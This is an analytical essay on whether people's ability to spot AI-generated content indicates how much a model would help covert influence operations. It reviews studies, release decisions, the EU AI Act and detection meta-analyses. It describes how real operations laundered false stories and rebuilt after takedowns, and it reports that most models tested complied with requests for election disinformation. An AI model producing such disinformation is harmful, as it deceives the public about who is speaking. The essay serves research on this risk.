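# Is human detectability a valid proxy for influence-operation risk?

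## What detectability measures and what is inferred from it

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change what a target audience believes, feels or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments run such operations against foreign and domestic publics, as do political parties and firms that sell the service. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made much of the content for these operations cheap to make, and developers and researchers have looked for ways to judge how much a given model would help an operator. In one common test, people see a mix of the model's output and human-made or authentic material and try to tell which is which. This measures human detectability, which is how well people can tell, without the help of software, that AI made or altered the content. Some evaluators also treat the result as a sign of risk, on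 the assumption that content is more useful to an operator when people are less able to spot it.

Detectability is appealing as a proxy partly because influence is hard to measure. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that the only rigorous evidence of influence is a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. Narratives, networks and platform metrics are intermediate variables. Outside researchers seldom have such a comparison, and as Ben Nimmo pointed out in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, they often lack reliable information even on what an operation is trying to achieve. Researchers have instead relied on what they can measure in a laboratory. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eighty-six articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to the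 information environment and found only nine that claimed to measure impact. Those nine were surveys or one-off experiments that tested, among other things, whether people could tell AI content from human content and how much they trusted their own ability to do so.

### The steps of an influence operation

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as any attempt to sway a target audience's opinions by secret or deceptive means. The definition covers any sender and includes true messages as well as false ones. A ministry that spreads accurate statistics through a hundred invented citizens is running an influence operation, because it deceives the audience about who is speaking. Some operators try to persuade, some to activate people who already agree with them, and some to distract an audience from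 a story that would hurt the operator. The quality of any single message matters much less when the goal is distraction.

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations into ten phases, which include acquiring and disguising accounts, planning, evading detection, posting to a chosen audience, and surviving a takedown. Operators skip phases freely, and none of the ten concerns how good the writing is. To judge what a generative model contributes, it is enough to divide an operation into five steps: obtaining and disguising accounts, producing content, distributing it, getting a response from the audience, and surviving attempts at removal.

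PeaceData, a sham news site that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2020, went through most of them. The agency set up email, payment and social media accounts and invented editors with AI-generated faces. It copied articles from authentic news sites and hired freelance writers who did not know whom they were working for, adding a political slant to some of the pieces. It shared links to the articles in sympathetic Facebook groups and asked the freelancers to pass them on to their own networks. When the operation was exposed, it denied everything, both publicly and in messages to its contributors. Because professional writers supplied much of the text, testing whether readers can spot AI-written articles would have revealed little about PeaceData.

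Many operations fail at distribution, regardless of their content. Nimmo and Hutchins describe a "post and pray" approach, in which operators post material online and leave users to find it. The Chinese operation Spamouflage often posted videos without hashtags or mentions that might have drawn an audience. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion once placed a blog about European politics on a forum for the Pakistani civil service. Even a persistent operator can have few real readers. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates European media, ran phony news outlets on Meta's platform, but Meta's analysts saw little amplification by authentic audiences, according to CyberScoop.

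The Internet Research Agency, a well-resourced operation, published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height during the 2016 US election, through 470 pages, accounts and groups, with a team of 400 people. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports these figures and an estimate that the material reached 126 million users on Facebook alone. Researchers still disagree about what the operation changed. A model that writes this much content for next to nothing removes one large cost, but an operation still needs accounts, groups and an audience. Lai and colleagues point out that the relation between the volume of content and the ability to reach an audience is complex and nonlinear.

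Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built this separation into a simulated social platform with up to 100,000 artificial agents. A post can affect a simulated citizen only if the platform makes it visible and the citizen encounters it. A preset rule then determines whether the citizen's attitude changes. Because that rule is an assumption, the simulation is not evidence of how real people respond, but its design shows how many conditions must be met before a convincing text changes someone's mind.

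### Three judgments that share one name

Researchers use the word "detection" for different things. In an origin judgment, a person decides whether AI or a human made the content, or whether an image or recording is synthetic or authentic. In a veracity judgment, a person decides whether what the content says is true. A person may also notice that somebody is trying to influence them, regardless of the content's origin or accuracy. Consumer psychologists have studied a closely related ability, called persuasion knowledge, since Friestad and Wright's work of 1994. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines it as including people's familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

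Experiments that ask participants to sort items into "real" and "fake" merge origin with veracity. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) object in *Can Humans Tell?* that a machine-written paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, although a real-or-fake task treats it as such. They gave participants a separate slider for each judgment. In a related study by the same team, *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers did worse than guessing at recognising the origin of truthful AI text but judged its veracity correctly about two times in three, a difference that a single "detection" score would have hidden. People who design labels for AI content face the same choice. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* separates the goal of telling viewers how an item was made from the goal of keeping them from being misled, which does not necessarily depend on whether AI was involved.

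Knowing that AI is present also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its influence. In the two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 participants wrote about public issues, some using an AI tool whose autocomplete suggestions favored one side. These users knew they were working with an AI, but their stated attitudes still moved towards the tool's position, and most were unaware of the bias in the suggestions and its effect on them.

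All three judgments diverge in the case of DC Weekly, a site that presented itself as American news but belonged to a Russian operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected its output from before and after September 2023, when its operators began to use a language model. From then on they used the model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media, often keeping the original facts, people and quotations, and published them under the names of nonexistent journalists. In some prompts, the operators asked for a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. The rewritten news served mainly to make the site look like a respectable newspaper in which they could place invented stories, such as one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

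A reader may come across one of the rewritten stories whose source was accurate. If she recognises the prose as AI-written, her origin judgment is correct, but many legitimate websites use AI too. If she checks the facts and finds them sound, her veracity judgment is also correct, and it may well raise her trust in the site. To be protected, she would need to know that the journalists are invented and that the site exists to launder false stories, and she can't learn that from either judgment.

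### The inference in both directions

People draw two conclusions from tests of human detectability. The first is that if viewers can tell that AI made the content, the model is of little use to an influence operation. The second is that if viewers cannot tell, the model is dangerous. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, since showing that obvious fakes are harmless would not show that unnoticed ones do damage.

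The inference from detectability to low risk is most plausible where the content works as forged evidence. If viewers see that a recording of a candidate taking a bribe is synthetic, they lose the main reason to believe the claim. Plenty of propaganda does not depend on being mistaken for a real recording. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, political consultants and influencers, around the two national elections of 2024. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, through labels or a cartoonish or hyperrealistic look, because this lowered their legal and reputational risks. They wanted to persuade people without deceiving them about a video's origin. Much of this was open campaigning, not covert operations, but it shows that a creator may choose detectability and still expect the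 content to work. Some covert operators even want to be discovered. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that an operator may hope discovery will worry a population, and that a flood of detected fakes can make people suspicious of authentic sources. They still treat low detectability as an advantage to propagandists in general, since most operations aim to change opinions directly.

It is also hard to infer high risk from undetectability, because undetectable content is common. People write it every day, and most of it changes nobody's mind. Among AI models, undetectability no longer separates the strong from the weak, at least for short news texts. Participants in Loth and colleagues' study could not reliably identify the output of any of six models, including open-weight models with only seven billion parameters, which almost anyone can run. The usual concern in an evaluation is uplift,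 meaning how much more an operator can achieve with the model than with existing tools. An operator who already has a free model whose text passes for human gains nothing from another model's undetectability. Any uplift has to come from elsewhere, such as better arguments, more languages or the ability to run many accounts at once.

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. A valid proxy rises and falls with the thing it stands for across the cases that matter. If human detectability is a valid proxy for influence-operation risk, an operator should, other things being equal, achieve less with a model whose output people spot more easily. This relation should hold for forged recordings, partisan memes, fake local newspapers and months of chat with an invented friend, or evaluators should know which of these it covers. An evaluator can establish this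 only with a specific account of who attacks whom, by what means and for what purpose, which security researchers call a threat model.

### How much of an item's effect survives detection

The inference from detectability to risk depends on two quantities. The detection rate, d, is the share of viewers who recognise a synthetic item as synthetic. The retained effect, r, is the item's effect on those viewers as a fraction of its effect on viewers who do not recognise it as synthetic. If r is 1, recognition makes no difference, and if r is 0, recognition eliminates the effect.

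Suppose that N people see the item and that it has an effect of size e on each viewer who takes it for genuine. Of the N viewers, (1 − d)N do not recognise it and respond in full. The other dN recognise it and respond with strength re. The total is Ne(1 − d + dr). Without any detection it would have been Ne, so the share of the effect that survives is

1 − d(1 − r).

The following table works this out for three detection rates.

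| Retained effect r | d = 0.3 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 10% |

If r is the fraction of its effect an item keeps when recognized, then at a detection rate of 0.6 the item keeps 94% of its overall effect when r is 0.9, 70% when r is 0.5, and 40% when recognition destroys the effect completely. Even in the last case, the operator can make up the loss by reaching 2.5 times as many people (1/0.4). That may be easy for an operator with a large network of accounts, but it is impossible for one trying to convince twelve members of a committee.

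The table also shows when detectability can work as a proxy. Tripling the detection rate barely changes the surviving effect in the top row but cuts it from 70% to 10% in the bottom row. Each additional point of detection reduces the effect by (1 − r) points, so a test of human detectability is informative about this kind of impact only to the extent that r is low. An evaluator who reports only d has assumed a value for r, usually without saying so.

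Most experiments report accuracy, which is not the same as d. Accuracy averages how often people call synthetic items synthetic and how often they call authentic items authentic. In a test with equal numbers of both, an accuracy of 60% is compatible with any detection rate from 20% to 100%. At 100%, viewers call every synthetic item synthetic, but they also call 80% of the authentic items synthetic. Viewers this suspicious may be less influenced by an operation's content, but they are also less influenced by the news.

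The formula assumes that an item affects all viewers equally, which will often be untrue of real audiences. Suppose half the audience is open to persuasion and detects the item 30% of the time, while the other half would never have changed its mind and detects it 90% of the time. The average detection rate is still 0.6, so with r at 0 the formula predicts that the item keeps 40% of its effect. It actually keeps 70%, because only the persuadable half could be affected, and that half misses the item 70% of the time. If the persuadable half were the better detectors, the formula would overestimate the remaining effect.

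The formula also leaves out backlash. People who recognise an attempt to fool them may turn against the cause it serves, which would make r negative. At a detection rate of 0.6, the item does its sponsor net harm if r is below about −0.67, meaning that each viewer who sees through the item moves away from the cause more than two thirds as far as a fooled viewer moves towards it.

Finally, the formula assumes that detection does not affect how far the item spreads. Viewers who recognise a fake may decline to share it, which would make detection more damaging to an operation than the table suggests, but they may also share it as a joke or a warning. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) report two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Labels that only identified misleading images as AI-generated had little effect on people's stated likelihood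 of engaging with the posts. Stated intentions are a weak guide to behaviour, but the result does not support the idea that recognition stops circulation. Some operators even use recognition to spread their material. According to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Operation Overload emails examples of its own fakes to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate.

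### Exposure and removal

Detection can also hurt an operation in a way the formula does not include. One viewer who spots a fake can report it, and the report may lead a platform to delete the item or an investigator to uncover the network behind it. That protects everyone who would have seen the material later, including people who would not have noticed anything wrong.

If each of 500 viewers independently has a 1% chance of spotting and reporting an item, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one report is therefore about 99%. On average, the first report comes from the hundredth viewer. Researchers who tested the same item might find that almost nobody could identify it and conclude that human detection is useless against it. But exposure and removal depend on whether anyone in the audience can spot the item, how many people see it,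 and whether those who spot it report it, so average individual accuracy is the wrong measure for them.

The people who spot influence operations often have far more expertise than the average reader. Goldstein and colleagues note that investigators often identify fake accounts by small cues, such as a misused idiom or a backtick where a native writer would have typed an apostrophe. Duplicated text across accounts has also exposed many campaigns, and a language model that words every post differently removes that clue, even if no ordinary reader had ever noticed it. Goldstein and colleagues list detectability among the limits on an operation's impact, beside resources and the quality of the content, and by it they mean the risk that platforms and researchers will discover the operation. Asking a panel of volunteers to label single paragraphs as human or AI does not measure that risk.

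The 99% is only the chance that someone reports the fake. The calculation assumes that viewers judge independently, which they do not if they all lack the same piece of knowledge. When no one in the audience can recognise the fake, 500 viewers are no more likely to report it than one. Platforms also receive false reports. If 1% of viewers wrongly report an authentic item, it too has a 99% chance of attracting at least one report among 500 viewers, so a platform cannot simply delete everything that is reported. Some platforms also do little about the reports they receive. The researchers who tracked Operation Overload found that Bluesky had suspended 65% of its fake accounts, while X had taken minimal action despite numerous reports.

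Removal may not last, either. Nimmo and Hutchins report that when Meta blocked Doppelganger's first imitation news sites, the operation created hundreds of new web domains to redirect people to them. After the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the campaign soon produced several strikingly similar sites under other names. Detection of this kind makes an operation harder to run, but how much harder depends on how quickly the operator can rebuild. Generative AI makes part of that rebuilding easier.

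### Which evidence bears on which quantity

Detection experiments, in which people judge whether items are synthetic, measure d among people whom a researcher has asked to look. Its value may differ among people scrolling through a feed. Experiments that report how the best participants did, as well as the average, can also provide evidence about removal.

Evidence on r has to come from experiments that measure what people believe or do after seeing content they know or suspect is synthetic. Labelling studies are the main source. One of them, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), found what its title states. If that result holds widely, r is close to 1 for policy arguments and d hardly matters there. But Wittenberg and colleagues' labels reduced belief in the claims implied by misleading images, which suggests that r is lower for images that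 pass as evidence.

The formula describes one item seen once, but many operations rely on repetition. People find repeated statements truer than new ones, whether or not they are true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* deals with operators who use AI to reword one message many times. Repetition experiments show how an effect grows over several exposures, and whether knowing that a claim is false or that its source is suspect stops that growth.

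Reach, N in the formula, is the number of people in the target audience who see the content. Laboratory studies cannot measure it, so it comes from platform data, takedown reports and investigations of real operations, which also show how long accounts survive. Reach is also a limited measure. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points to operations that work by building relationships and joining communities, where the operator may intend N to be small.

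## How evaluations and rules have used human detection as a sign of risk

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the rest in order of size over the next nine months, and it cited readers' ratings of the model's text when it explained the last two releases. Developers and researchers have since cited people's reactions to AI content when discussing misuse, but they have seldom measured the same thing or drawn the same conclusion.

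### GPT-2: credibility ratings and a release decision

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release of OpenAI's GPT-2 and two studies by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch. In the earlier study, the researchers gave each version of the model the opening of a New York Times article, generated 20 continuations and picked the three or four most readable by hand. Readers found the results credible about 66% of the time for the version with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and about 75% of the time for the versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged the synthetic articles credible, against 83% for real Times articles. It wrote that such findings made it "generally more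 cautious" about releasing language models, and released the 774-million version in the same announcement.

In the second study, from October 2019, no one hand-picked the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three versions, all from the first sentence of a Times report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. Two hundred people per version each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on scales from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain summed the three ratings and rescaled the total to 1–10. The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest.

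The top two scores differ by only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. The index is in effect the sum of three answers on a four-point scale, minus 2, so the gain is about 0.06 of a point per question. Kreps and McCain concluded that the largest model did not have a significantly higher capability for misuse than the one OpenAI had already released. In November OpenAI wrote that the results made it "more inclined to release" the largest version, because the increase in credibility seemed low.

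This is the clearest case among the documents discussed here of a human rating feeding into a decision to release a model. But the rating came closer to measuring whether respondents thought the story was true, mixed with their judgment of its style, rather than detectability. Nobody asked them whether a machine had written the story, and although several suspected "fake news", none wrote that they doubted it had a human author. Respondents often noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, and one wrote that it sounded like something Trump would let happen.

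OpenAI sensibly asked how much the new version would add to what was already public, but its inference from average credibility to capability for misuse was weak. Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are equal, and Kreps and McCain themselves expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. The average also matters less to an operator who can generate twenty drafts and post only the best one. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model's advantage lay mainly in its best output. Nineteen of the 200 people who read the largest model's stories gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also found that further training on narrow collections of text tended to make GPT-2's writing seem more human, so ratings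 of the untuned model probably understated what a determined group could produce with it.

The credibility score added to other reasons OpenAI had for the release. OpenAI had seen useful applications of GPT-2, had found little sign of planned misuse on the forums it monitored, and had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

### GPT-3: a test of origin, and a separate look at attackers

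*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the next model, reports an actual test of whether people could tell human writing from machine writing. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had models of different sizes write articles of about 200 words for them. Around 80 Americans per model then read a mix of real and generated articles and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers ran the same quiz with a deliberately bad model.

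Excluding noncommittal answers, participants were right 86% of the time in the quiz with the bad model's articles, 76% with the smallest GPT-3's, and 52% with those of the largest, which has 175 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was about the same for longer articles of about 500 words, at 88% for the bad model and 52% for the largest GPT-3. It varied widely between individual articles, and readers judged one about a split in the United Methodist Church correctly only 12% of the time.

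The paper presents the test mainly as a measure of writing quality, but a later section on misuse calls the result "a concerning milestone", treating undetectable text as a sign of higher risk. OpenAI also looked for evidence of misuse. It monitored forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud, and found no successful use of language models since GPT-2. It also consulted professional analysts about well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones. The analysts had seen no change in these groups' operations and judged that language models might not be worth a large investment. Nobody had convincingly shown that the models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and their output was still difficult to control. OpenAI concluded that the threat from low- and mid-skilled actors was not immediate.

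In 2020, OpenAI had a model whose news articles readers could hardly distinguish from real ones, and an assessment that attackers had little immediate use for it. Both findings can be true because detectability alone does not determine risk. The obstacles the analysts described were reliability and control. The paper does not base any decision about release on the 52% detection figure.

### DisElect: a threshold for "humanness"

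In a 2024 study, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London tested both whether people could detect AI-written content and whether models would generate the content when asked. The study covers 13 models, from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 3, and divides an operation into four stages: a news article, a fake account's biography, a post reacting to the news, and replies to the post.

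For the cooperation test, the team wrote 2,200 requests, called DisElect. Half were about voting in British towns, such as a false claim that the date of the vote had changed. The other half were about claims against 50 members of Parliament, such as misuse of campaign funds. Another language model sorted the responses into compliance, refusals, evasive answers and incoherent text. Only three models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, explicitly refused more than 10% of the requests in any category. They refused more often when the request specified a right-wing persona. Models that refused harmful requests also tended to refuse some harmless election questions.

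The detection test consisted of three experiments with 780 British participants each, 2,340 in all. Two used a false accusation against a member of Parliament, one from a left-wing and one from a right-wing perspective, and the third used a false change of date for local elections in London. Each participant saw the work of a single model, which comes to about 60 people per model in each experiment. At every stage they read 15 items by the model and 15 by people, along with the request that had produced them, and labeled each item as human or AI. The researchers defined a model's humanness as

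humanness = (AI items labeled human) / (all labels given to AI items).

Because participants had only two options, this is 1 − d, where d is the detection rate. Nine of the 13 models averaged above the researchers' 50% threshold, led by Llama 3 at 62% and Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. The researchers described the nine models' content as indiscernible from human writing.

The threshold does not quite support that description. Suppose participants label 55% of a model's items as human but 80% of the human-written items as human. The model clears the threshold, yet participants are detecting a difference, with an overall accuracy of 62.5%. Comparing the model's items with the human ones is more informative, and the researchers did this too. On average, participants labeled texts by Llama 3 and Gemini as human more often than texts written by people. That held in both experiments about politicians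 but not in the one about London, where local knowledge may have counted for more. The human texts came from another research team, not from professional propagandists or real residents, so "more human than human" here means more convincing than other researchers doing the same exercise.

Refusals, a safety feature, also lowered the humanness scores of Llama 2 and Gemma. The experiments included some of the refusals these models had produced in place of posts, and participants easily recognised them as AI. An evaluator who saw only the average score might conclude that such a model writes unconvincingly, even though the rest of its output was among the most convincing in the study.

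The team inferred that current models can produce high-quality content for election disinformation at far lower cost than traditional methods. "High-quality" here means the text passes as human. The experiments did not test whether anyone believed the false voting date or thought worse of the politician, and the researchers acknowledge that it is not yet known how effective such operations are. They offered their results to researchers and policymakers as a benchmark, and no release or policy decision depended on them.

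### VASA-1 and the flaws in synthetic faces

Reassurances based on detectability are easier to find in research on synthetic video. *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a Microsoft system that turns one photograph and a voice recording into a video of the person talking, fast enough for a live conversation. In its discussion of risks, the paper acknowledges that people could use the system for impersonation, then adds that the videos "still contain identifiable artifacts", that measurements show a gap between them and real videos, and that a neural network the team trained could tell the two apart with 97.8% accuracy.

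Only the remark about artifacts concerns what a viewer might see, and it includes no number. Software produced the measurements. On the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real clips, VASA-1 scored about 106 and real videos about 29 (lower is better). VASA-1's faces also moved their heads less than real speakers do, but it scored better than real video on how well the lips match the sound. None of this measures how many people would notice that a clip was synthetic. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it*, most casual viewers would never think to question many of the sample videos.

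Microsoft did not treat the flaws as sufficient protection. According to Biometric Update, it had no plans to release a demo, a product or further technical details until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly and in line with regulations. The technology news site The Stack dates this statement to 15 April 2024 and reports that Meta held back a speech model until synthetic speech became easier to detect. Meta was working on hidden fingerprints that were meant to make detection trivial without affecting how the speech sounded, so they would not have helped an unaided listener.

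*LivePortrait* (2024), which describes a method for animating still portraits, similarly notes in its ethics statement that the results currently "exhibit some visual artifacts that could aid in detecting deepfakes". In both papers, the reassurance is temporary because developers work to remove the flaws it relies on. The LivePortrait team lists jitter among the limitations it plans to address, and Xu and colleagues suggest how a stronger model could deal with hair and clothing, which theirs does not handle properly.

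By December 2025, the argument had shifted from detection by human viewers to detection by software. *VASA-3D* (2025) describes its results as visually realistic but cites as reassurance that forgery-detection models can easily distinguish them from authentic videos. *SyncTalk++* (2025) calls its videos "visually indistinguishable" and warns of harmful uses, but also proposes looking for rendering defects, such as implausible pixels when the head appears from a new angle. *Real3D-Portrait* (2024) describes a plan to make its videos detectable on purpose, with a visible watermark so that the public could easily tell they were fake. Such a watermark helps against careless users but does little to stop an operator who can crop it out or switch to another tool.

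Most recent papers of this type instead link concerns about misuse to how realistic their talking heads are. *ARTalk* (2025), *EditYourself* (2026), *SoulX-FlashHead* (2026) and *CapTalk* (2026) all do this, and they recommend watermarks, labels or better detectors. *Talk Like You* (2026) extends the concern to a person's manner of speaking. Its method imitates how a person moves their mouth, which acquaintances may recognise, so it could remove a clue that people might otherwise use to spot a fake.

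None of these documents argues that a model poses little risk because people can spot its output. VASA-1 and LivePortrait come closest, since both mention visible flaws as a mitigating factor, but neither draws that conclusion, and Microsoft acted against it. The inference from realistic or undetectable content to higher risk appears in at least nine documents: OpenAI's announcement of August 2019, the GPT-3 paper, the Turing Institute's study, and six of the papers on talking heads. The documentation of commercial image and voice models may contain more examples of either kind. Ethics statements in research papers are short and often formulaic, and those quoted here offer no evidence that realism leads to harm. Still, developers do put in writing that realistic or undetectable content raises risk, while the idea that detectable content poses little risk seems to be mostly an unstated assumption.

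### Apparent authenticity in the EU's AI Act

European law also considers how content appears to people, but uses this to decide when disclosure is required. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make such content must disclose that it is artificial. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties begin to apply.

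The definition combines a judgment about origin ("authentic") with a judgment about truth ("truthful"), and it does not specify how many people the content would have to fool. It excludes videos that no one could mistake for recordings, probably including much of the cartoonish campaign material that creators in India made in 2024, although they expected it to persuade voters.

A separate rule covers systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots. Their providers must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. The rule on deep fakes has no such exception, although the definition of a deep fake has a similar effect. Publishers of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI, however mechanical or natural the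 text sounds, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

These rules set out when people have a right to know that something is artificial. They do not rank content by how much it would help an influence operation, so an evaluator can't cite them as evidence that recognisably artificial content is harmless.

### The case for the proxy

The best argument for testing detectability is that covert operations depend on deception about who is speaking. An operator who runs a hundred invented citizens wants readers to believe that many people share an opinion. The Turing Institute's researchers say a successful operation needs both realistic content and scale, because together they suggest a groundswell of public opinion. A good argument may still persuade a reader who knows that a machine wrote it, but a hundred posts that she recognises as machine-written are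 not evidence of what her neighbors think. For this kind of operation, the retained effect, r, could be close to zero even if the individual messages remain persuasive, and the detection rate would then matter a great deal.

Detectable failures also create work for the operator. The GPT-3 paper considers a bot whose posts are fine 99% of the time and incoherent 1% of the time. At the Internet Research Agency's peak output of about 1,000 items a week, ten posts would be incoherent, and someone would have to read all 1,000 to find them. A model that never produces such posts can run unattended. In this respect, a detection test measures how much human supervision the output needs, which operators care about.

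Visible flaws also help defenders, even when they are rare. The Middlebury researchers tested an automatic detector on text from versions of GPT-2 they had trained on extremist material. It recognised only a small share of the synthetic texts but almost never mistook human writing for AI. They noted that if such a detector flags even one or two percent of an account's or network's output, experts have reasonable grounds for suspicion. The same reasoning applies to human readers who rarely raise false alarms. Repetition can also be a clue. In the Turing Institute's London experiment, models whose texts resembled one another more closely tended to score lower on humanness.

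The tests are also cheap and easy to repeat. OpenAI needed about 80 people and 25 headlines per model to show that detection accuracy generally fell towards chance as the models grew. Measuring a real campaign's effect on an election would take far more time and money, so an evaluator comparing a dozen models before a release date may reasonably start with detection tests.

However, detection rates are comparable only within a study, where every model faces the same task. When Kreps and McCain tested the largest GPT-2 in 2019, none of the people who read its stories wrote that they doubted a human had written them. In the Turing Institute's experiments, GPT-2 was one of the two models that participants identified most easily. The Turing Institute used a version with additional training to follow instructions, gave it different tasks and, unlike Kreps and McCain, told participants to look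 for AI. By 2024, people had also grown used to chatbots. Depending on which study they used, an evaluator would have reached opposite conclusions about how detectable roughly the same model was.

The tests are also now less useful for comparing models. Loth and colleagues found that even with small models, readers could only guess whether a person or the model had written a news text. Scores can rise above the level of guessing if, as OpenAI anticipated, readers find a model's writing more human than writing by people, as they did with Llama 3 in two of the Turing Institute's three experiments. But a higher score in that range shows only that the text fits readers' idea of how people write.

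## How well people detect AI-generated content in experiments

In experiments, most people do only a little better than guessing when telling AI-generated content from authentic material. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis, pools 56 papers with 86,155 participants. It counts synthetic text, audio, images and video as "deepfakes" and includes only studies that used high-quality fakes. The table shows the average accuracy for each medium with its confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages consistent with the data.

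| Medium | Pooled accuracy | Confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% | 8 |
| Video | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% | 26 |
| Images | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% | 18 |
| Text | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% | 15 |
| All media | 55.54% | 48.87–62.10% | 67 |

Every interval in the first meta-analysis includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, but this does not prove that people guess. With only eight results on audio, the true average there could be anywhere from 38% to 83%, and the overall interval only just includes 50%. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise estimate for a narrower task. It pooled 51 experiments in which 13,197 people judged still pictures of faces, and their average accuracy of 56.1% was statistically above chance. The overall averages of the two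 meta-analyses differ by only about half a percentage point, and both are compatible with a real ability that is too small to be of much use to a viewer looking at a single picture.

Individual experiments vary far more than these averages suggest. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of fakes that imitate existing people and considered them too different to pool. When researchers asked participants directly whether an item was fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.43%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the technique. In one of the studies, participants were right about 91.3% of face-swapped videos, but only 52.6% of those in which software had changed the mouth to fit new words.

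Movement seems to help people detect AI-generated faces more than it helps programs. The University of Florida (2026) reports a large study in which participants did no better than chance on still pictures of faces, while programs were up to 97% accurate. With videos, the programs fell to chance and people outperformed them.

### Which generators the evidence covers

Much of this evidence concerns tools that developers have since replaced. Somoray and colleagues searched for studies up to December 2023, and the literature search for *As good as chance* ended in October 2024. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) took all their synthetic items from generators available before 2024, including DALL-E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion for some images. They warn that people may already do worse than these results suggest, because the technology keeps improving.

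*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) covers 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers explicitly doubted that people could detect AI content better than chance. In six, with 916 participants, they concluded that people could, and in the rest they took no clear position. AI voices were the easiest to detect. All three estimates for voice were statistically above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

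In one of these studies, 104 participants correctly identified 63.7% of AI-generated photorealistic images overall, but only 29% of those made with the generator FLUX.1-dev. An operator can choose the generator, so the 29% is more relevant to risk than the average. Studies published in early 2026 used models that are now at least several months old, and often much older, so published detection rates are more likely to be too high than too low for the best current tools.

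### Hits, false alarms and response bias

Cooke and colleagues asked 1,276 people in North America to sort images, recordings and videos into authentic and synthetic. Participants scrolled through the items as they would through a social media feed, and the researchers reminded them to keep to their usual browsing speed. The clips lasted five or six seconds. Average accuracy was 51.2%, and it varied little between media, from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for videos with sound. (For videos with sound, participants chose among four answers, depending on whether the picture, the sound, both or neither was synthetic, so 50% is not an obvious benchmark for guessing.)

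The overall score combines participants' 64.6% accuracy on authentic items with their accuracy of only 38.8% on items with synthetic content. Psychologists describe such results using signal detection theory, in which a hit is a synthetic item that a viewer calls synthetic and a false alarm is an authentic item that a viewer calls synthetic. The hit rate is therefore the detection rate, d. Response bias is a viewer's tendency to prefer one answer regardless of the item.

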